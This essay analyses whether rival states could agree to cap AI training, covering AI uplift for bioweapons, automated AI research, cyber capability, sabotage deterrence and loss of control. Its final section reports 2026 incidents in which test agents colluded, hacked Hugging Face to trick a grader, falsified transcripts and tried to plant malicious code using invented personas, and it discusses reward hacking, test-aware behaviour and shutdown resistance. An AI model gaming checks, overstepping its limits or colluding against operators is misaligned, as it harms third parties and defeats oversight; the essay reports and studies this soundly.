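The trial's conditions also made the task easier than a real plot in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a terrorist would have to obtain equipment and materials without alerting suppliers or the police. But the participants worked alone, in four-hour sessions, and could not ask anyone for help, while a real group could pool its skills and keep trying for years. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*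 says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

Novices may be the wrong people to study, because a terrorist group might recruit people who already have some training. No public laboratory trial has measured how much AI helps such people. In June 2026, however, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and the company's trial with biologists supports that judgment. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

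Uplift in a laboratory also does not translate directly into attacks, which require someone who intends to carry them out. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters how a much stronger trial result would change the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling of that likelihood. The 2025 trial makes fivefold uplift unlikely for that year's models, but no comparable trial exists for the models of 2026.

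### Why states fear terrorism but have little reason to cap training

Governments can fear terrorist use of AI without a precise estimate of the risk. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by GCSP, a security-policy institute in Geneva, observes that almost no government disputes the danger of AI helping people make biological and chemical weapons. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in October that AI could change the biological weapons threat, as EconoTimes reported in *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Washington and Beijing have also discussed a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

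A government loses very little by blocking this kind of help if its own laboratories already employ specialists who know what a chatbot would teach an amateur. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires states to keep such weapons from non-state actors, so denying those actors AI help is a modest extension. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) similarly notes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other states mostly have to deter a state programme. A government would have more to lose at CB-2, because its own laboratories could also want help with entirely new weapons.

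A training cap has much greater drawbacks than several measures that target terrorists more directly, because it also restricts AI for medicine, industry and defence. But most of those measures depend on keeping attackers from obtaining a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work.

| Measure | How it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | The developer runs the model on its own computers and can close accounts | Fails |
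| Customer checks | Only verified organisations get the riskier functions | Fails |
| Model safeguards | The model refuses dangerous requests and filters block dangerous answers | Users can remove them |
| Security for weights | The developer protects the files against theft | Too late |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Suppliers check orders and customers before they ship DNA | Still works |

Anthropic combines several of these measures. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer. Anthropic can also watch for misuse because the model runs on computers it controls. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that in September the company said it had blocked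 scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development.

Safeguards also block legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A company can make this kind of correction quickly and without a rival government's agreement, whereas a treaty limit on training would be much harder to adjust.

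DNA screening is valuable because it doesn't depend on which model an attacker uses. But it needs to improve, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert in tests of evading it. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, therefore calls for governments to put layered defences in place before AI-enabled weapons have been shown to work. An attacker would then have to get past every layer, so no single layer has to be perfect.

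Governments could coordinate against terrorist use of AI without limiting each other's AI. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* proposes that the US and China adopt common rules on dangerous outputs, share information about people who attempt misuse, and set up a hotline for crises. Common rules matter because a terrorist will look for the least restrictive model in either country. None of these proposals requires either government to let the other's inspectors count the chips in its data centres.

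### The open-weights objection

The case for cheaper measures is much weaker if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because four of the five measures in the table then stop working and nobody can recall the copies. The last chance for full control is then the decision to train the model or, at the latest, the decision to release it.

Reflection AI's tests of 13 open-weight models show that most have little built-in protection against biological misuse. The company gave each model 398 high-risk biological requests that it should refuse. The highest refusal rate was 77%, and Beam's was 65%, but ten of the 13 models refused fewer than 36%. All 13 also scored between 48% and 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, where a score of 31% beats the median expert.

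Reflection AI justified releasing Beam by arguing that it adds an immaterial amount to what existing open models offer. The argument is reasonable for any one release, but developers can repeat it indefinitely. If every developer compares its model with those already public, each can add a little and none will be responsible for the total. A fixed standard based on what a model can do, rather than on what others have published, would avoid this.

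The objection is most pressing for China, whose companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 in June 2026. If the American lead of six to nine months holds for biology, a Chinese company could have a model of similar ability between December 2026 and March 2027. If it published the weights as usual, anyone could run the model at home, without the access controls Anthropic applies to Mythos 5. These dates are rough because the lead varies between skills, but they leave little time for negotiation.

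Even so, the objection most directly supports a limit on release. A developer could train a large model, keep the weights secure and sell supervised access. A ban on publishing dangerous weights would also be easy to monitor, since everyone can see what is published. But a violation would be irreversible by the time anyone saw it, so governments would need to test models before release instead of relying on punishment afterwards.

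Such a ban would mainly hurt Chinese developers and the foreign users who depend on free models, because American companies keep most of their best models private. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the dialogue behind Chan's essay, argues against broad limits on the spread of AI because he fears they would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Beijing might accept a ban that covers only models with proven weapons capability, but it would probably want something in return, such as access to American safeguards or testing methods.

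The case for a training cap is stronger if release rules are unreliable. An insider could leak a model's weights, criminals could steal them, or a government could fail to control its own companies. Weights can't be leaked or stolen if the model was never trained. If such failures were so common that measures short of a cap removed less than half of the harm, a cap would pass the test in the two-state illustration.

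But a cap would do less against terrorism than that argument suggests. Every model already published would stay in circulation. The cap would also miss specialised tools for designing biological molecules, some of which Chan lists among the riskiest and which developers generally train with far less compute than large chatbots require. Total compute is also a poor measure of this danger. On a test of practical virology knowledge, Reflection AI found that Kimi K3 and its predecessor Kimi K2.6 both scored 50.5%, more than twice the experts' 21.1%.

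Improvements in training efficiency weaken a cap further. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match that model in December 2026 with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only just above the limit. If it falls tenfold a year, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough. The limit would have to keep falling to deny terrorists a given capability.

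So at best, a cap would delay terrorists' use of dangerous AI. A delay of a few years could be valuable if governments used it to make DNA screening universal and to prepare for outbreaks. But they can do both without a cap, and the trials so far don't show a danger large enough to make the United States and China give up larger models for that delay.

### Whether terrorism could open the way to a wider agreement

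Supporters of a cap might still want to begin with terrorism because it is the easiest danger to agree on. GCSP's article argues that states almost always start regulating a new technology with narrow, practical steps rather than a comprehensive regime, then expand the rules from there, as they did in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. Qi similarly expects small joint projects to build working-level trust that could later support a more ambitious agreement.

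Some of the groundwork would carry over. Officials would get to know each other and agree on how to test models. They might also settle on compute as a common measure. South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework already use roughly 10²⁶ FLOP to help identify the most advanced systems, and the article reports that a draft bill in the US Congress aims for a similar threshold.

However, a developer that crosses one of these thresholds faces more scrutiny and may then carry on, whereas a cap would forbid the training run. The historical examples did not require states to limit themselves either. Rules for civil aviation made flying safer without limiting how many aircraft a country could build, and disease surveillance did not require any state to give up an advantage. These examples show that narrow cooperation can deepen, but not that it turns into mutual restraint.

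Cooperation against terrorists also reveals little about whether a rival would honour a training cap. Neither state gains by helping terrorists, so each would keep an agreement to stop them even if it intended to cheat on one that required giving up an advantage. If China or the United States saw the other reliably block dangerous customers, it would learn that its rival is competent and willing to talk, but much less about what the rival would do with a chance to automate AI research in secret.

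The greater risk is that the agreement stops at access rules. Zheng Lefeng, who also replied to Chan, says that the objective is "not to constrain each other's AI development" but to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors. That condition makes cooperation politically possible but rules out a cap. Such an agreement would create offices to check customers, share warnings and report incidents, but none would have the authority or expertise to limit a government's own training runs. If the access rules worked, they would also remove the danger that had justified the negotiations.

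Negotiators could reduce that risk by stating from the outset that access rules address only misuse, and by including shared tests for dangers that originate with the developer, such as automated research and loss of control. The test results could then give both governments a reason to reconsider a training cap. Without such tests, an agreement against terrorism would make both countries safer from outsiders but leave each free to build more powerful systems.

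## Automated AI research and cyberattack as both danger and advantage

A government may both fear and want automated AI research and offensive cyber capability, because they could give it an edge over a rival. A terrorist's new weapon gives neither Washington nor Beijing such an edge. An AI system that designs better AI systems might escape human control, but it might also bring its owner faster growth and better weapons. A model that can find flaws in a bank's network can also find them in a defence ministry's.

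*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They doubt that rivals will voluntarily give up dangerous AI capabilities, because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities", and they expect rivals to hold back only under threat.

### How a lead in automated research grows

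AI researchers propose changes in method, test them in small training runs and use the ones that work in the next large model. Once a model can do part of this work, each improvement speeds up the search for the next one. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for a version of this loop with no people in it. They imagine an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

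The need for chips to run experiments and the dwindling supply of easy discoveries also slow the loop. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. She treats a model's capability as dependent on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. By her estimate, efficiency must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for better methods alone to double the pace of overall progress.

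Researchers' labour is only one input to better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra puts the figure needed today at about ten, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Cotra warns that the gains could compound quickly as the models improve.

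Even a twofold speedup is enough to transform a race if only one side has it. Suppose the leader starts seven months ahead, which was the average American lead over China from 2023 to 2025. If the leader now makes two months of progress at the old pace every month, while the follower makes one, the gap grows from 7 months to 19 in a year. If the leader's speed doubled again in the second year, the gap would reach 55 months by the end of that year.

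The table shows the position after one year for different speeds, where 1 is the old pace.

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level | Age of the leader's model that the follower now matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 10.6 months | 8.2 months |
| 2 | 1 | 19 months | 9.5 months |
| 3 | 1 | 31 months | 10.3 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |

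Analysts usually report a lead as the figure in the last column, which is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best. When the leader's speed doubles, that figure rises only from 7 months to 9.5, although the follower is now 19 months from catching up. A government that watches the usual figure could miss most of the change.

If both sides double their research speed, neither pulls ahead, and the follower trails by half as much time as before. The strategic advantage therefore comes from being the only side with automated research. A follower may also speed up by copying published methods or stealing secrets. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

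### Measurements of the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this process has begun. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

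The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests. METR judges overall that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

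METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

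AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR makes a narrower claim about well-specified tasks and leaves open how far the gains extend to messier work. The models cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

Other tests confirm that AI cannot yet fully automate AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published but the agents had not seen. In that technique, a model learns from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a broader trial in which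 six models tried 11 tasks from Epoch AI's work and could not yet replace its staff. These results are compatible with METR's, since a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to do their job alone.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. METR reports that Anthropic made the redactions to keep confidential details from helping its competitors. This suggests that Anthropic expects rivals would move faster if they knew what its researchers know.

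Outsiders would have struggled to detect the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop. The change is visible in the scores of Anthropic's internal models, but a foreign government would not normally have those scores.

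Even insiders disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

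METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, citing what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. A treaty triggered by the speed of research would have the same problem, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. Two governments could read the same data and disagree in good faith about whether one of them had broken the agreement.

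Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The laboratory attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

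Six weeks later the laboratory's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed its recent gains and faster releases to progress in recursive self-improvement, according to *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), from the Chinese news account 观点新媒体. He added that Google would not give up human oversight entirely. The October finding is better evidence because it comes with measurements, while the November remark may reflect a real change, a looser use of the term or a wish to keep up with competitors. Whatever the reason for the remark, a leading laboratory now presents the feedback loop as a strength.

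Anthropic has also shown some restraint. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. A leading company may therefore slow down without a treaty, but this decision binds only Anthropic, and the smaller-scale research that matters most to the feedback loop continues during the delay.

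### Cyber capability and the value of a secret flaw

Every attack on a computer system starts from a weakness that the system's owner has not fixed. Finding a weakness helps both sides, because the owner can repair it and an attacker can exploit it until then. AI has made weaknesses much easier to find. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

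Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That share has barely changed, but with twice as many flaws recorded, attackers exploit about twice as many, or roughly 1,400 this year. The count of recorded flaws leaves out unreported ones, such as those an intelligence service finds and keeps secret.

Fixing software flaws is now slower than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Large companies can do better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026).

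Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this delay gives attackers a lasting advantage over power grids and water systems. Operators often cannot shut these systems down to update them, and some systems depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. By comparison, a web browser that updates itself every few weeks is much safer. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of possible "superweapons", which would let a state subdue rivals without disabling their nuclear deterrent, includes a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. The United States and China both have such infrastructure, so each has reason to fear this weapon and to want it.

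AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how the company's Mythos Preview model and one researcher attacked HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. They took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to develop an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK was not yet in use, so Anthropic could publish the attack safely, and the designers withdrew the scheme the next day. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents and human experts had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, a system that some older equipment still uses.

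The December findings were more sensitive because they concern cryptography that now protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both will finish their own switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

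The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) adds that, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. Washington also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was valid. Other governments learned from the public statement that weaknesses existed, but not where they were.

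The companies had a sound reason for this order, because criminals could have used their methods if they had published them before operators could switch. But a government that learns of a weakness early can protect its own networks and, if the weakness allows, read other countries' traffic while it remains exposed. A Chinese official cannot tell a purely defensive delay from one that also serves American intelligence. The United States would have the same doubts if two Chinese companies found such a weakness and told Beijing first.

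A secret weakness also loses its value quickly. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others may soon do the same. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model now performs as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six to seven months ago. If that gap also applied to cryptography, a freely available model could find similar weaknesses by mid-2027. The gap may be longer, since the models that found these weaknesses are more advanced than the ones on sale.

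Cyber capability gives rivals some reason to agree on disclosure rules or on targets, such as hospitals, that neither will attack, but much less reason to accept a training cap. A cap would leave today's models available to attackers while denying defenders better models to find and repair flaws. Each government would also give up a tool that its intelligence services use against the other every day, and it can reduce its own losses without a cap by patching systems and replacing old cryptography. Cyber capability would become a stronger reason for a cap if governments believed the next models could cripple a country before anyone could patch the flaws.

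### Mutual fear as a reason for a limit

Rival states could still agree to cap AI training even if automated AI research promises an advantage, because whatever one state could gain from dominance, its rival would lose. The more powerful automated research looks, the more each government should fear that the other will have it first. A government that is unsure of winning may therefore prefer an agreement that keeps both states from developing it.

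Hendrycks and colleagues go further, arguing that a rival with a very powerful AI could either lose control of it, which would endanger every state, or keep control and dictate terms to the others. A state that fears for its survival therefore has reason to stop the project whether or not it believes the system is controllable. Disagreement about loss of control, which can prevent an agreement in the game models, would then matter less, because a government that fears an uncontrolled AI and one that fears an AI under its rival's control would both want the rival's project stopped.

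The leader also has reason to fear, because a desperate rival may attack before the leader can use its advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, and both rivals built their weapons. These cases show that a rival's progress can make leaders consider extreme measures, but also that leaders who are very afraid may neither attack nor reach an agreement.

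Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile missiles, leaving a nuclear power unable to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence used them. If Fearon is right, the argument for restraint is stronger, because the winner of a race would gain less than it hopes while still risking loss of control over the AI. But Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

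Fear supports a limit only if both governments feel it at the same time. A state with a growing lead may stop fearing its rival just as the rival becomes most afraid. The best time to agree is therefore before one side accelerates, but that is also when the evidence that the capability is real is weakest.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that fear can restrain rivals without a treaty. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It works in five steps:

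1. Each state spies on its rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think that at most companies an unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software would be enough.
2. If a project looks like a bid for dominance, the rival sabotages it covertly. Insiders can tamper with data or weights, and hackers can degrade a training run so that the model turns out badly.
3. If covert sabotage fails, the rival moves to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities.
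4. Each state knows that the other can do this and expects its own bid for dominance to fail, so it does not try.
5. To avoid attacks on harmless projects, states accept inspections and make clear what would provoke them.

They believe that the first four steps already describe relations between the major AI powers. The fifth takes deliberate work. They want states to put data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified and keep AI chips away from terrorists. They also hope that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied, without revealing secrets. Such inspections link sabotage to a cap, because the threat of attack gives a state a reason to open its data centres that it would otherwise lack.

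The two-state illustration shows how reliable sabotage must be to deter a state from racing. A state that raced alone to automate AI research gained 15. Suppose its rival's sabotage succeeds with probability q, and that success ends the project and its danger and destroys equipment worth 10 to the racing state. The racing state's expected gain is then 15(1 − q) − 10q, which is negative when q exceeds 60%. A larger prize raises this threshold. Racing alone to controllable superintelligence was worth 75, so sabotage would have to succeed more than 88% of the time to deter it.

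METR's study shows how hard it would be to know when to attack. Eleven weeks of invited access produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". A spy with the same files would know no more. Satellites can easily spot large data centres, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are serving customers or running thousands of automated AI researchers. A state that waited for certainty would probably act too late, but acting on suspicion would sometimes mean attacking an ordinary commercial project.

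Secrecy also weakens the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the unpredictability of training runs useful because engineers may mistake sabotage for a bug. But a state that doesn't know it was attacked learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A state may also blame its rival for a genuine bug and retaliate.

The danger of escalation is greater still. A physical attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, and the two governments have not agreed on what would justify one. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states can define the steps of escalation in advance, as nuclear rivals did, and that cyberattacks make physical strikes unnecessary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that such threats are credible, while in Root's RAND model mutual sabotage is the likely result of rivalry rather than a check on it. These are different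 problems, because the threats don't deter if nobody believes them but may start a war if states carry them out.

Sabotage might not stop a determined project either. Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that a state could not easily hide a giant data centre underground. It would take three to five times as long to build as usual, cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total and still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. But a state could divide research among many ordinary data centres, keep copies of its models and rebuild what it lost. Its researchers would also still know what they had discovered. If the leader had already run at double speed for a year, an attack that halted all its work for six months would cut its lead only from 19 months to 13.

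The proposal also conflicts with any attempt to limit cyber capability. Under it, states would expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects, and the skills used to disable a data centre's cooling system can also be used against a hospital's. A government that relied on sabotage to restrain its rival would resist a cap that weakened its ability to carry out such attacks. Mutual fear of automated research can help bring both sides to negotiate, but their threats of sabotage depend on an offensive capability that both would want to keep.

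### Why a compute cap may push effort into algorithms

If fear did persuade both governments to cap training compute, a laboratory could keep improving its models only through better methods. It could use the chips that would have trained larger models to test ideas and to run AI systems that do research.

In Cotra's simple model, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the computing power used for experiments, just as it does with labour. If a cap freed enough chips to double that computing power, discoveries would come about 41% faster. The gain would be smaller if laboratories lacked the staff or good ideas to use the extra chips.

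If automated AI researchers made algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, the lower figure in Cotra's estimate, they could cancel the whole effect of the cap and leave AI advancing at its old pace. If efficiency normally improves threefold a year, it would then improve by 3 to the power of 2.5, or nearly sixteenfold. Before the acceleration, growth in compute and efficiency together produced about a fifteenfold gain each year. After about 20 months of this faster progress, instead of four years at the normal rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's runs of 10²⁶.

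These figures assume that laboratories can keep finding improvements that work at small scale, but some past improvements helped mainly in large training runs. A cap would also prevent laboratories from training larger models that are better at AI research, which would weaken the feedback loop. It would therefore achieve more if imposed before AI can do research alone, because after that point existing models could continue the work.

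Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of the same problem, because it postpones one large training run while smaller experiments continue. The company's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research acts on the feedback loop more directly. A treaty could do the same by limiting the computing power that laboratories use for experiments, or by restricting research itself, as some draft agreements do. But inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were, and a rival government would see much of the information that Anthropic redacted to keep it from other developers.

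## Evidence that advanced AI could escape every state's control

Automated research and cyber tools give their owner an edge, so every government has a reason to keep them. An AI system that has escaped control seems different, because nobody can use it against a rival. Loss of control could therefore give rival states a common interest in a cap, by the following argument:

1. A developer may build a superintelligence that nobody can control.
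2. An uncontrolled superintelligence would harm its builder and the builder's rivals alike.
3. Building one would therefore give a state no advantage.
4. Rival states would therefore all gain by preventing anyone from building one.

This shared-loss argument is the main basis for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted terrorism, economic upheaval and even wars that AI might provoke, but not AI systems able to take power from people permanently. Governments would have to accept the argument before anyone had built such a system, so they could judge it only from theory and the behaviour of weaker systems.

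### Why control might fail

A modern AI model's behaviour comes from training, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can edit the model's parameters by hand to give it a particular goal. Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice either.

Rendall and colleagues describe two ways in which training can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing, because they have to use a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a capable model may earn the reward without doing the job. Or they may reward the right behaviour without knowing why the model produces it, just as an employee who works only when watched can have the same record as one who cares about the work. Current models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it seems.

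A superintelligence with the wrong goals could harm people without being conscious or hating them. More resources help with almost any goal, and a system can't achieve its goal if it is switched off. The superintelligence would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, perhaps by copying itself across the internet or persuading people to leave it running.

This reasoning is plausible, but it concerns systems that don't exist. Some philosophers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to discover good values by itself. Rendall and colleagues reply that such a system might recognise those values and still not act on them, but they accept that nobody knows whether its goals would conflict with human ones. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

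### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The people who designed the exercises estimated that 30 to 40% were impossible to solve in the permitted way.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could trick it.

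Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, and together the agents achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 active during the main phase soon joined it. At least 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the cases they found were small trials. The agents said they were trying to fool the grader, not people.

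OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they analysed it with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them. The investigation gives a good account of what the agents did in the attack, but the agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

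The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had a different failure the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting harm. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

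AISI's test setup contributed to the incident. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking, and faulty instructions made some tasks appear impossible. AISI is also unsure how well the agents understood that their targets were real. But these factors don't fully explain the agents' behavior, because in some runs they overstepped their limits even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

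Anthropic found four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Such behaviour therefore seems rare, though the scan does not give a failure rate. Only 9.2 million transcripts showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic relied on Claude to review them.

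### From today's models to superintelligence

These incidents show that training does not reliably keep capable agents within limits they understand, that agents can cooperate against their operators' wishes, and that operators can fail to notice for days. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic behaved this way, so the problem is not specific to one company.

The incidents don't show that a superintelligence would escape control. The agents were trying to complete a task, not to take power, in tests that rewarded hacking, and people could stop them. Better monitoring, tighter network controls and solvable tasks would probably have prevented much of the harm. Optimists can reasonably see the incidents as the engineering failures of a young industry, but pessimists can reply that the same rule-breaking would be far more dangerous in a system people couldn't stop.

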